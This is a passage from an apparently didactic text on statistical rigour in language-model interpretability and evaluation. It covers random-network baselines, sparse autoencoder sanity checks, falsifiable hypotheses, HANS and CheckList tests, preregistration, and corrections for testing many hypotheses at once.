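| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the opposing model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

In three of the four datasets, the original weights were much more useful than the opposing ones, so they contain information about which words matter. In the fourth, Anaemia, the two did equally well.

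The two papers disagree partly about what an explanation has to do. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that moving weight around among the same words produces infinitely many alternative maps, most of which would give the reader the same explanation. Alternative maps matter when they move the weight to irrelevant words and the answer stays the same. Jain and Wallace found many such maps, which is good reason not to read one attention map as the cause of one prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter's results support a more modest use of attention maps, which is to find words to examine. Neither paper studied transformers, which spread their attention over many layers and heads.

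### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signals significantly predicted the emotional situations. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, much like the search through 768 random neurons for a match.

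*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to neural networks. It tests a BERT model with entirely random weights, using 300 sentences from film reviews, for correlations between the model's activations and the sentiment of the reviews. Several correlations passed the usual 5% threshold, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance. A correction for multiple comparisons should remove the correlations, as it would have for the salmon. The probe's accuracy is harder to deal with, because a probe on a random network can also perform well above chance on new sentences.

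The paper therefore replaces chance with random networks as the standard for comparison. The researcher runs the whole analysis on the trained network and on a number of random ones, then calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks scoring at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks).

Suppose a researcher found neuron 287 by searching all 768 neurons in a layer, and that on held-out sentences it correctly separates noun phrases from other words 91% of the time. The researcher makes 99 random networks and treats each in the same way, searching its 768 neurons on the exploration sentences and scoring the winner on the held-out ones. If two of the 99 winners reach 91% or more, then

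p = (1 + 2) / (1 + 99) = 0.03.

The added 1 counts the trained network itself. If training had made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would finish in the top three 3% of the time. If no random network reaches 91%, p is 1/100 = 0.01, the smallest value possible with 99 random networks. A researcher who wants to reach 0.001 needs 999 random networks. The line-up of 20 plots follows the same logic, with a viewer's judgment in place of the score.

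The search has to be repeated on each random network, just as the null maps in a fair line-up have to be selected as carefully as the real one. The earlier coin-flip calculation also accounted for the search, but it assumed that neurons are independent. Comparing with random networks doesn't require that assumption, because their neurons respond to real sentences and their activations are correlated, as they are in the real network.

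A p-value can be small even when training made little difference. If all 99 random winners scored between 88% and 90%, p would be 0.01, but training would have added at most three points. The researcher should report that gap as well.

### What the test did to probing results

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tests the method on three kinds of probe, using 100 random networks for each. The first probe predicted the sentiment of 1,000 IMDB sentences from each layer of BERT. It did far better than guessing at every layer, but its results were not statistically distinguishable from those on the random networks at any layer. A random network still gives each word its own set of numbers, so averaging them over a sentence preserves some information about which words the sentence contains, and words such as "great" and "awful" are strong clues to its sentiment. The result doesn't rule out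 that BERT represents sentiment. The trained network's advantage grew in the later layers, and a larger sample or a harder task might have made it clear.

For parts of speech, the probes did best in BERT's middle layers, as in earlier research. Only the probes on these layers significantly outperformed probes on random networks, and their advantage was much smaller than over a baseline that always guesses the most common tag. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already present in the representation of each individual word and remains after passing through random layers.

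The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the small model Pythia-160M. Researchers have taken success at this task as a sign that language models build a map of the world. This time the random networks kept the trained word representations and had random weights only in the later layers. The word representations alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers improved it slightly. By the final layers, the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above the random ones. The model does learn something about geography in those layers, but much of the probe's success came from the word representations, which a comparison with guessing would not have shown.

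### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

The same question applies to the features on sites such as Neuronpedia. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on randomised versions of the same models (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the descriptions, mainly by fuzzing.

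In many settings, especially in the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. Heap and colleagues also fed the trained model fresh random noise each time a word occurred, so that no word had a consistent representation. The scores for these features were close to chance. A shortcut in the scoring, such as using the position of the marked word, would have raised these scores too, so the high scores probably did not come only from such a shortcut.

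A little algebra shows how random weights can preserve meaningful features. Suppose a word's representation x is a mixture of a few active features, z, so that x = Dz, where D contains the direction for each feature. A layer that multiplies x by random weights W produces

Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z.

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the same few features are active, so an autoencoder may find them again in the output. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, but Heap and colleagues saw similar behaviour in small random networks that include the extra steps. They also saw some signs that such networks make the features easier to separate.

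Features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular words, while features in the trained model's later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract ideas. The description scores did not reflect this difference. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned to compute, especially if the feature responds to a single word. Heap and colleagues say that their result does not show that autoencoders on trained models fail to find meaningful features.

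In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In their most successful version, each feature's direction started at random and had to stay close to where it started. On Gemma 2 2B, the descriptions of these features scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. They conclude that the usual scores are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

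That conclusion is reasonable, but "close" leaves more room for learning than the word suggests. The directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. In this 2,304-dimensional space, a random direction and a real feature typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. A direction that keeps 0.8 of its random start can still reach about 0.6 with the real feature, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The stricter versions did worse. With the directions completely fixed, the autoencoder accounted for 58% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for a fully trained one. When the researchers instead fixed what each feature responds to, only about 30% of features had descriptions scoring above 0.7.

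Their experiment with artificial data is harder to dismiss, because they knew which features the autoencoders should find. They built activations from 3,200 known features, most of them rare, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

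Another control keeps the trained language model and retrains the autoencoder from a different random start. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that only 30% of features were shared between runs for an autoencoder with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. A feature that appears in just one run may still be useful for exploring the model, but it is a poor basis for claims about the model's own parts.

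### Which control is fair

A random network has learned nothing, but it preserves much of the structure of the real sentences it receives, in which articles come before nouns and some words are common. Suppose a random neuron happens to respond to "the", and its activation fades over the next few words. It will be active in many noun phrases, and it may match neuron 287's score. Neuron 287's activations would still predict noun phrases. The match would only weaken the further claim that training produced a noun-phrase detector.

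A control should remove the claimed cause of the pattern and keep everything else that could produce it, so the right control depends on the claim.

| Control | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| A random tag for each word | The trained model and the identity of each word | Could the probe have memorised the words? |
| Labels shuffled at each position | The trained model and the effect of position | Does the probe find more than position? |
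| Random weights throughout | The text and the network's design | Did training matter at all? |
| Random layers, trained word representations | What the model knows about single words | Do the later layers add anything? |
| Noise in place of each word's representation | The trained layers | Does the pattern need consistent words? |
| A partly trained model | What the model learned early | Does the pattern come from later training? |

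A control that removes too much, such as a feature that comes from pure noise, makes almost any other feature look meaningful. A control can also be too strict. For example, the untrained network nearly matched ELMo's second layer on accuracy, which made it look as if the layer had learned nothing.

"Random weights" can mean several things. Heap and colleagues used the Pythia models from before training, and also generated new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones. The second kind behaved more like the trained model, perhaps because training changes the overall size of the weights. A researcher who tries several kinds of random network and reports the one that gives the smallest p-value reintroduces the problem of forking paths, so the control should be chosen before the test.

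A random control rarely takes enough compute to justify leaving it out. Randomizing the weights requires no training, and shuffling the labels doesn't even require running the model again. During exploration, opening the same display on one random network is a quick way to discard a bad idea.

### Explanations as estimates

"The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" calls beating a random network a low bar and proposes, more broadly, treating every explanation of a model as a statistical estimate. A researcher who describes a network as "looking up the state, then naming its capital" is proposing a simpler model to stand in for the real one. Under the paper's proposal, the researcher specifies which questions the simpler model should answer, which kinds of simpler model are allowed, and how to measure its errors. The best explanation is the one with the smallest average error, and the researcher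 should report how uncertain the choice is.

Sometimes several explanations tie for the best. The paper gives the example of a small network that copies its input, either 0 or 1, to two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. One researcher claims that the answer travels through A, and another that it travels through B. Each can switch off the other's unit and show that the output is still always right. Because both explanations fit perfectly, more inputs or a comparison with random networks won't settle the matter, but an intervention will. If the input is 0 and someone sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, which the explanation through B alone cannot predict. Setting B to 1 refutes the explanation through A alone in the same way, so only the explanation that includes both units fits all the results.

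In a real network, nobody knows in advance which intervention will separate the rival explanations, and the paper offers no general method for finding it. Its experiments cover only probes, although other researchers have built similar tests for circuits, which are groups of components that together carry out a task. The paper argues that better tools would not replace this approach, because many of the proposed improvements, such as smaller probes and random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies that researchers have introduced one case at a time. Except in exploratory work, it says, researchers should state which alternatives their evidence rules out and which it leaves open.

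## Stating a hypothesis so that it can fail

A control can count against a claim only if the claim predicts how the control will differ. "Neuron 287 has something to do with noun phrases" doesn't predict anything definite. It would look right if the neuron were on for 90% of noun phrases, and someone could still defend it at 30%.

To turn this impression into a testable claim, the researcher has to choose a population, a measure, a comparison and a result that would refute it. The population is the set of cases the claim covers, such as the words in English newspaper articles. The measure might be whether the neuron is on, meaning that its activation reaches 0.5. The comparison could be with words outside noun phrases that come equally soon after "the" or "a". The claim might then be that the share of words for which the neuron is on is at least 20 percentage points higher inside noun phrases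 than among the comparison words. A difference of 5 points would refute it, even if the researcher had collected many striking examples.

### Four versions of one hypothesis

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that the field relied too much on intuition. They mainly complain that researchers too rarely stated falsifiable hypotheses or said what they would expect to see if a hypothesis were wrong. They add that an attractive picture can make people feel they understand a network even if it is inaccurate. Without measurements, researchers have to judge by eye, which is impractical for many models and inputs and makes it easy to pick examples that fit the hypothesis. Researchers also often present a method as a way to explain models to people without testing it on people. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2017 experiment in which saliency maps did not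 help people predict the answers of a model that answers questions about images.

They don't want researchers to give up intuition, which they call "an indispensable first step", but they use the bell curve to show how it can mislead. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, nearly all the values lie in a thin shell at about the same distance from the centre, whereas in one dimension most lie near the centre. A layer of a neural network also has hundreds of dimensions, so intuitions about it need checking. Researchers can test an idea with a different tool from the one that suggested it.

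Leavitt and Morcos show what a good hypothesis looks like by improving a bad one in three steps. The hypothesis is about feature-selective neurons, which respond much more to one feature, such as curves in an image, than to others.

| Version | The hypothesis, in short | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function | Nothing that anyone could test |
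| Weak | If selectivity is important, networks will contain selective neurons | An observation that could fail |
| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the highest accuracy, switching off selective neurons will lower accuracy | An intervention and a measure |
| Strong | Switching off curve neurons will lower accuracy on round objects, and more so for more selective neurons. If the network relies more on combinations of neurons, switching those off will do more damage | A specific pattern and a rival hypothesis |

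The very weak version can't fail because nobody has defined "foundation". The weak version could fail in principle but probably won't, because a search through enough neurons will find some that seem selective, whether or not the network uses them.

The average version replaces "important" with "necessary" and specifies an experiment, but it lacks a comparison, since switching off almost any neuron might lower accuracy a little. The strong version adds one by predicting where accuracy will fall. If switching off curve neurons harmed the recognition of square objects as much as round ones, the hypothesis would be wrong even though accuracy had fallen. The strong version also includes what the researcher should find if the rival hypothesis is right.

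Leavitt and Morcos say that the strong version separates what is necessary from what is sufficient, but their own argument elsewhere in the paper suggests that it doesn't. They point out that a trained network has learned to work with all its neurons present. Switching one off can therefore show that this network depends on it, but not that networks need to learn selective neurons at all. To study that question, they had trained networks with a penalty on neurons that respond selectively to one class of input. These networks largely worked without such neurons, and some performed better. The strong hypothesis would be more accurate with the wording "necessary in this trained network".

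### Groups of errors that other people can reproduce

Vague terms cause similar trouble when researchers study a model's mistakes. They usually read a sample of errors and sort them by apparent cause. In *Errudite*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) reviewed ten papers that did this. The samples ranged from 50 to 200 errors, averaged 85.5, and often covered less than 5% of the model's errors.

One study tested whether error categories mean the same thing to different people. Ten specialists who had built question-answering models tried to reproduce a published analysis of BiDAF, a 2016 model that answers a question by selecting words from a Wikipedia paragraph. BiDAF's developers had sorted 50 of its errors by hand, and one of their categories was "imprecise answer boundaries", where the model selects roughly the right words but starts or stops in the wrong place.

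Each specialist wrote a rule for this category and applied it to all of BiDAF's errors. On average, they rated their confidence that their rules matched the original description at 4.8 out of 5, but the rules covered anywhere from 13.8% to 45.2% of the errors. One specialist allowed an answer to be off by up to two words at each end, which covered 22.1%. Another ignored the answer's position and required a large overlap in wording, which covered 13.8%. Both rules are reasonable readings of the same phrase, so a percentage for "boundary errors" means little unless the rule is reported with it.

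The tool Errudite makes the user write this rule as a query. For example, "long questions" might become "questions of more than 20 words". Errudite then applies the query to the whole dataset, including the questions the model answered correctly.

Counting correct answers as well as errors can change the conclusion. Asked who created the 2005 theme for "Doctor Who", BiDAF answered John Debney, who had arranged the 1996 version, instead of Murray Gold. Four of the ten specialists independently suspected that BiDAF identifies the right type of answer, such as a person or a date, but picks the wrong one when the paragraph contains several. A query for such errors seems to support the idea, since it found 192, or 5.7% of the total.

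BiDAF gave exactly the right answer to 80% of the questions whose answer was a name, date, number or similar item. When the paragraph also contained other items of the same type, it still got 79% right. When it chose an item of the right type, it was right 88% of the time. The specialists who had believed the hypothesis rejected or revised it after grouping questions in this way.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A correct answer nearly always has the right type, so the 88% comes from a group that excludes many errors but hardly any correct answers. The 80% is also a poor baseline because it includes the questions with distracting items. If nine in ten questions had such items, 79% on those and 80% overall would imply about 89% on the rest. Comparing questions with and without distracting items would show whether the items lower accuracy.

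### Rewriting the suspected cause

Grouping errors precisely doesn't show what caused them. The 192 paragraphs all contained a distracting item, but BiDAF might have failed for another reason. Errudite therefore lets the user write a rule that changes every example in a group. Wu and colleagues replaced each wrongly chosen answer with "#" and ran BiDAF again. It gave the right answer in 91 cases. In 56 it chose another wrong answer, nearly always of the right type, and in 45 it selected the same place in the text, even though that place now contained "#".

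Wu and colleagues conclude that distracting items confuse BiDAF in many of its failures. The result supports this, but it needs a control, because removing the model's first choice forces it to choose again, and its second choice may often be right regardless of the first one's type. The researchers could have applied the same rule to errors where BiDAF had chosen an item of the wrong type. If about half of those had also become correct, the shared type would not be the explanation.

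Rewriting examples can also provide evidence against a cause that seems obvious. BiDAF, asked when the chemist John Mayow died, answered "1641-1679". The software had treated the two years as a single word, which seemed to explain the error. If so, putting spaces around the dash should fix it. A rule that did this changed 13 examples of this kind, but only four of the answers became correct.

In 90-minute sessions with Errudite, every specialist found at least one thing they considered an insight, with an average of 2.1 each. They strongly agreed that the tool made insights easier to find (4.9 out of 5), but they rated the usefulness of the rewriting rules lower (3.6), and a few worried about unintended effects of the edits. The study had no comparison group and no check on whether the insights were correct. The best evidence for the method is that it led people to change their minds about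 the distracting items.

### Turning a suspicion into a dataset

Existing data sometimes contain too few sentences that would test a hypothesis, so researchers have to write new ones. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) did this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* for models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that these models take shortcuts, such as answering "yes" whenever the second sentence contains only words from the first.

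They had good reason to expect this. In MNLI, a standard training set for the task, they counted 2,158 pairs that support the word-overlap shortcut and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the first sentence contains a negation and the second doesn't, so a model could learn to treat negation as an exception and keep the shortcut.

McCoy and colleagues built a dataset called HANS to test for three shortcuts. For each, they wrote five sentence templates in which the shortcut gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 examples from each template. They chose words that made both sentences in each example plausible, so that a model couldn't succeed by rejecting absurd ones. Where an example depended on a verb's grammar, they used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in the training data in each relevant construction, so a failure would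 be hard to blame on unfamiliar verbs.

BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. Its results on HANS were very different:

| Shortcut: answer "yes" if the second sentence is... | Example where this is wrong | Accuracy where the shortcut is right | Accuracy where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made of words from the first | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
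| An unbroken run of words from the first | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| A complete grammatical unit of the first | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

Guessing would give 50% in both columns, and a model that reasoned correctly would do well in both. HANS was also hard for people. Workers recruited online scored only 76%, but they did about equally well whether the right answer was "yes" or "no", so they were probably not using the shortcuts.

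These results fit the hypothesis closely, though not perfectly. BERT got none of the examples right in which the subject and object were swapped, but it got 39% right when the first sentence joined two nouns with "and". HANS contains no pairs in which the second sentence introduces new words, so results on HANS alone can't distinguish a word-overlap shortcut from a tendency to answer "yes" to short, artificial sentences. A matching set with new words would help separate the two explanations.

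McCoy and colleagues also trained BERT on 30,000 additional examples built in the same way as HANS, and its accuracy rose to 100% in all six categories. In a follow-up, they removed the passive sentences whose answer was "yes" from the additional training data. BERT then got every such sentence wrong, probably because it had learned to answer "no" to passives. A model can therefore pass a test suite by learning its templates, so a pass is weaker evidence of general ability once similar examples have entered the training data.

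*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method that helps users test many suspicions, whereas HANS tests one in depth. Users work through a list of abilities, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and write up to three kinds of test for each. A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known answers. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet about an airline. A directional test makes a change that should push the answer one way. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make the model rate it as more positive.

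Each test has a definition of failure. In the invariance tests, for example, a sentiment model failed on a sentence if its answer changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1. Templates with interchangeable words produce hundreds of test sentences from one idea.

The negation tests show why the choice of sentences matters. On a standard set of film reviews, BERT and its variant RoBERTa were right on 91.5% and 93.9% of the sentences that contained negation. But on sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT failed 84.8% of the time and RoBERTa 7.2%. When neutral words separated the negation from a positive word, the failure rates were 74.0% and 30.2%. Commercial systems from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed at least 90% of the time on both kinds. These models date from 2019 and 2020, and current ones may do much better, but a model could still score well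 on a benchmark's negated sentences overall and fail on one kind of negation.

Ribeiro and colleagues also gave 18 people two hours to test a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. The six who worked without help found an average of 2.2 bugs that they considered worth fixing. The six who received the list of abilities found 5.5, and the six who received both the list and the templates found 6.2. The groups were small, but most of the gain seems to have come from the list, which helped people decide where to look, rather than from the templates.

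### Making "the model struggles with negation" testable

Suppose a researcher exploring a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative writes that "the model struggles with negation". In a case study by Tenney and colleagues, a salience map marked "not" and "ultimate" in the same review, so perhaps the trouble arises when "not" applies to a superlative such as "best" or "worst".

The researcher first has to decide what "struggles" means, because different measures can support different conclusions. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models minimal pairs of prompts with and without a negation. The models preferred the right answer on 92 to 97% of the positive prompts but on only 45 to 58% of the negated ones, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". By this measure, they seem to struggle badly. Yet in 95 to 98%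 of pairs, adding the negation moved the model's preference towards the answer that was now correct, although the shift was often too small to change which answer it preferred.

Zhou and colleagues trace part of the problem with negation to attention in the later layers, which favours words that often occur together. Disabling this attention raised Llama 3.1's accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%, although they used the same prompts to choose the best layer to start from. A researcher who measured only accuracy might have concluded that the model could not process negation at all.

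For the film reviews, the researcher might settle on the hypothesis that the model errs more often on sentences in which "not" negates a superlative than on the same sentences without "not".

| What the note left open | The researcher's decision |
|---|---|
| Which sentences? | Sentences from film reviews in which "not" governs a superlative, as in "It's not the best film of the year" |
| What counts as struggling? | Giving a label that differs from the one human readers agreed on |
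| Compared with what? | The same sentence without "not" |
| What would refute the claim? | An error rate with "not" that is no higher than the rate without it |

A few awkward cases remain. "The best film not to win an Oscar" contains "not" and a superlative, but the "not" doesn't apply to the superlative. "Ultimate" means something like "best" but isn't grammatically a superlative, so a strict definition would exclude the sentence that suggested the hypothesis. The researcher can use a strict or a looser definition but has to choose before seeing the results.

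Removing "not" from a sentence usually changes the correct label, so each version needs its own. Readers may disagree about whether "not the best film of the year" is a criticism or faint praise. Before running the model, the researcher should drop the sentences that readers disagree about.

The sample should include sentences with "best" and sentences with "worst", and the researcher should report the results for each group separately. The crude rule that "not" means a bad review usually gives the right answer for "not the best film", so a test on such sentences alone could make the hypothesis appear to fail even though the model handles negation badly.

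The hypothesis would also be true of a model that has trouble with every "not", with or without a superlative. To test whether superlatives make the trouble worse, the researcher needs a second set of pairs with ordinary adjectives, such as "It's not a good film" and "It's a good film". Suppose that adding "not" raises the error rate from 5% to 20% with superlatives and from 5% to 19% with ordinary adjectives. The hypothesis would be true, but the superlatives would account for only one of the 15 additional percentage points.

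If the hypothesis fails, the researcher has learned something specific, but the original note could still be right in another sense. The model might handle "not the worst film" well and fail on "I thought it would be awful, but it wasn't". That would be a new hypothesis and would need its own test.

### The hypothesis has to come first

All of these methods require someone to suspect the right thing first. Errudite can count any group of errors that a user describes, but the user has to think of the description. HANS covers three shortcuts, so a model could do well on it while relying on a fourth.

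People's first ideas about a problem also tend to be narrow. Wu (2022), in *Interactive AI Model Debugging and Correction*, gives the example of experts who want to teach a model that negation changes sentiment. They may rewrite "is" as "is not" but miss "could have been", which can turn praise into criticism without the word "not". Testing more sentences that contain "not" will never reveal this omission.

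A list of abilities helps with this. Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for one of the commercial systems. The team already had its own tests for negation, but with CheckList it wrote new ones, including some for implied negation such as "I wish it was good", and discovered many bugs it hadn't known about. However, the list came from people who already knew that negation was worth testing. Ribeiro and colleagues also warn that when the commercial systems passed simple fairness tests, this showed only that they were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

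## Testing the hypothesis on new examples

A researcher who knows what result would refute a hypothesis still needs to test it on examples that played no part in suggesting it. The easiest way to get them is to set some aside before exploring. Before opening this held-out data, the researcher writes down the measure, the number of examples and the analysis. The researcher then runs the analysis once and reports the size of the effect and its uncertainty, whatever the result.

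All the reviews of one film should go on the same side of the split between exploratory and held-out data, because they share names and phrases. If a program generates the sentences from templates, the researcher should hold out whole templates. A researcher who sees the result, changes a threshold and runs the test again has used the held-out data for exploration, and needs new sentences for the next test.

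Methods with settings to tune need their examples split three ways. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared the parts of a model that copy common words with the parts that copy rare ones. They used 70% of each set of 1,500 examples to find those parts, 15% to choose settings and 15% for testing. They chose the main setting on a mixture of common and rare words to avoid favouring either group.

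### What a perfect score on a small sample shows

When Tenney and colleagues searched a set of film reviews for "not", their model classified all 56 matching sentences correctly. If the model's true accuracy on such sentences is a, the chance of 56 correct answers in a row is a⁵⁶. This chance falls to 5% when

a = 0.05^(1/56) ≈ 0.948.

At one-sided 95% confidence, then, the result rules out only accuracies below 94.8%. A model that gets one such sentence in 50 wrong would still produce a perfect score about a third of the time. The same calculation gives very different limits for other sample sizes:

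| Perfect score | Lowest true accuracy it is compatible with |
|---|---|
| 5 out of 5 | 54.9% |
| 20 out of 20 | 86.1% |
| 56 out of 56 | 94.8% |
| 299 out of 299 | 99.0% |

A visual tool makes it easy to select a group of five or 20 examples, and a perfect score looks the same on screen whatever the group's size. The limits also assume that the examples are a random sample of the sentences the claim covers, so they don't hold if the user looked through many groups and picked one for its perfect score.

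### Preregistration and the objections to it

Preregistration lets other people check that the plan came before the results. The researcher enters the hypothesis, the design and the analysis on a website that records the date, follows the plan as closely as possible, and reports any departures from it. The practice is increasingly common in medicine and psychology, but *Preregistering NLP Research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) found only four papers that mentioned it in the main archive of natural language processing (NLP) research.

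They list questions that a plan should answer, such as what the researcher will vary and measure, which data the researcher will use and how to split them, and how the analysis will test the hypothesis. A separate list, for studies in which people read through a model's errors, covers what kinds of error the researcher expects, how the researcher will sample the outputs, and how many people will judge them. These readers always begin with some expectation of what they will find, and writing it down makes real surprises easier to recognise.

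The plan should also fix the sample size. Suppose a researcher runs an ordinary significance test after 50, 100, 150 and 200 examples and stops at the first p-value below 0.05. If there is no real effect, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 13%.

Van Miltenburg and colleagues prefer a stronger version, the registered report, in which reviewers judge the plan before the study begins. If the reviewers accept it, the journal promises to publish the results, so a negative result is as likely to be published as a positive one.

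*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents objections to preregistration in a dialogue between two invented philosophers. One of them imagines Hippocrates examining a group of soldiers with brain injuries and then registering only the hypothesis that already seems to hold. Requiring registration before any data is collected would prevent this, but it would also allow only one registered study per dataset, and few NLP papers introduce new datasets. This objection is serious for researchers who share a few benchmarks, but it matters much less to someone who can collect 200 new sentences in a day.

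Another objection is that negative results are harder to establish than positive ones. One success shows that a technique can help, but showing that it never helps would mean trying every version of it on every dataset. This is a fair point about general claims, but it doesn't apply to a hypothesis about one model and one kind of sentence, because both outcomes concern the same limited set of cases.

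Preregistration could also push researchers towards safe questions, since much good work starts from wanting to understand a model rather than from a hypothesis. Van Miltenburg and colleagues don't ask for preregistration of exploratory work. They quote Gelman and Loken, who say preregistration hardly seems possible for most of their own projects because their most important hypotheses came from looking at data. When more data are available, Gelman and Loken suggest following the discovery with a preregistered replication.

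Søgaard and colleagues also worry that researchers would register ideas just to claim them, and that making a prediction public would make people more attached to being right. They conclude that conferences should require preregistration only where a false result could do serious harm, as in medical or legal software. That seems reasonable for plans that reviewers have to read. A dated file in a public code repository takes perhaps an hour to write and gives most of the same protection for a claim about neuron 287, although no system can stop someone determined to cheat from "preregistering" a finished study.

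### A worked test of the negation hypothesis

The following example is invented. A researcher wants to test whether a model errs more often on sentences in which "not" negates a superlative than on the same sentences without "not". The plan specifies 200 new pairs, such as "It's not the best film of the year" and "It's the best film of the year". Human readers have agreed on a label for every sentence. The results are:

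| | Model right without "not" | Model wrong without "not" |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right with "not"** | 160 pairs | 10 pairs |
| **Model wrong with "not"** | 24 pairs | 6 pairs |

The model errs on 30 of the 200 sentences with "not" (15%) and on 16 of those without it (8%).

In 166 pairs the model got both sentences right or both wrong, so these pairs can't show which version is harder. The exact McNemar test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the other 34. If "not" made no difference, each of the 34 would be equally likely to fall either way, like a coin flip. The p-value is the chance that 34 coin flips split at least as unevenly as 24 to 10. Writing C(34, k) for the number of ways to choose k pairs out of 34, it is

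p = 2 × [C(34, 0) + C(34, 1) + … + C(34, 10)] / 2³⁴ ≈ 0.024.

The hypothesis passes at the usual 0.05 level, provided it was the only one the researcher tested. The researcher should also report the uncertainty of the difference. An approximate 95% interval is

0.07 ± 1.96 × √(34 − 14²/200) / 200,

which runs from 1.4 to 12.6 points. The true effect could be almost negligible or nearly twice the observed one. Nor does the result show that superlatives are to blame, since that takes a second set of pairs with ordinary adjectives.

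The researcher was also a little lucky. If the true rates were the observed ones, a test with 200 pairs would give a p-value below 0.05 only about 60% of the time, and a test with 400 pairs about 90% of the time. Someone who expects an effect of this size should therefore plan for 400 pairs. If a test with only 200 pairs doesn't give a p-value below 0.05, the hypothesis may still be true.

### Correcting for several hypotheses

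Suppose the researcher had tested ten hypotheses about negation, sarcasm, long sentences and so on using the held-out reviews. If all ten were false and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass at the 0.05 significance level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten tests, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is at or below 0.05/10 = 0.005. This keeps the chance of any false discovery to at most 5%. The negation hypothesis fails because its p-value is 0.024.

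The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which two statisticians published in 1995, allows some false discoveries but limits their expected share among the accepted results. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives the one in position k a limit of k × 0.05/10. The researcher then finds the last p-value that is at or below its limit, and accepts that hypothesis and all those before it. Here is an invented set of ten:

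| Position | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 (negation) | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.030 |
| 7 to 10 | 0.15 or more | 0.005 | 0.035 to 0.050 |

Bonferroni accepts two hypotheses and Benjamini–Hochberg accepts five, including negation. If the other nine p-values had all been above 0.05, negation would have ranked first, where the limit is 0.005, and failed under both methods. The verdict on negation depends on the results for other hypotheses, such as sarcasm, because Benjamini–Hochberg controls the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted hypotheses, and one false discovery among five is a smaller share than one out of one.

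Bonferroni suits a short list of claims that must each be reliable individually. Benjamini–Hochberg is better for screening hundreds of neurons when a later test will catch the false positives. In both cases, the number of tests includes every hypothesis the researcher tried on the held-out data, reported or not. It doesn't include ideas the researcher dropped while exploring other data. The researcher should choose the method in advance, because the negation hypothesis in this example passes under one method and fails under the other.

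### Sentences from the same template

These calculations all treat the examples as independent, but test sentences often aren't, because researchers tend to produce them in batches. For example, Zhou and colleagues wrote 162 questions about negation and put each into four templates, which gave 648 items. If a model knows that frogs are amphibians, it will probably get all four versions of a question about that fact right.

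How much this matters depends on how closely the answers to the four versions of a question agree. At an accuracy near 50%, 648 independent items give a 95% margin of error of about 3.8 percentage points either way. If the four versions always came out the same, there would be only 162 independent results and the margin would be 7.7 points. The actual margin is between these two figures.

The invented test could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the 200 pairs came from ten templates, 20 pairs each, and "not" raised the number of errors in eight templates and lowered it in two. If we count templates instead of pairs, the chance of a split at least this uneven is 0.11, so the hypothesis would no longer pass. This cruder test ignores the size of the difference in each template, but it matches the claim better if the claim is about film reviews in general rather than these ten sentence patterns.

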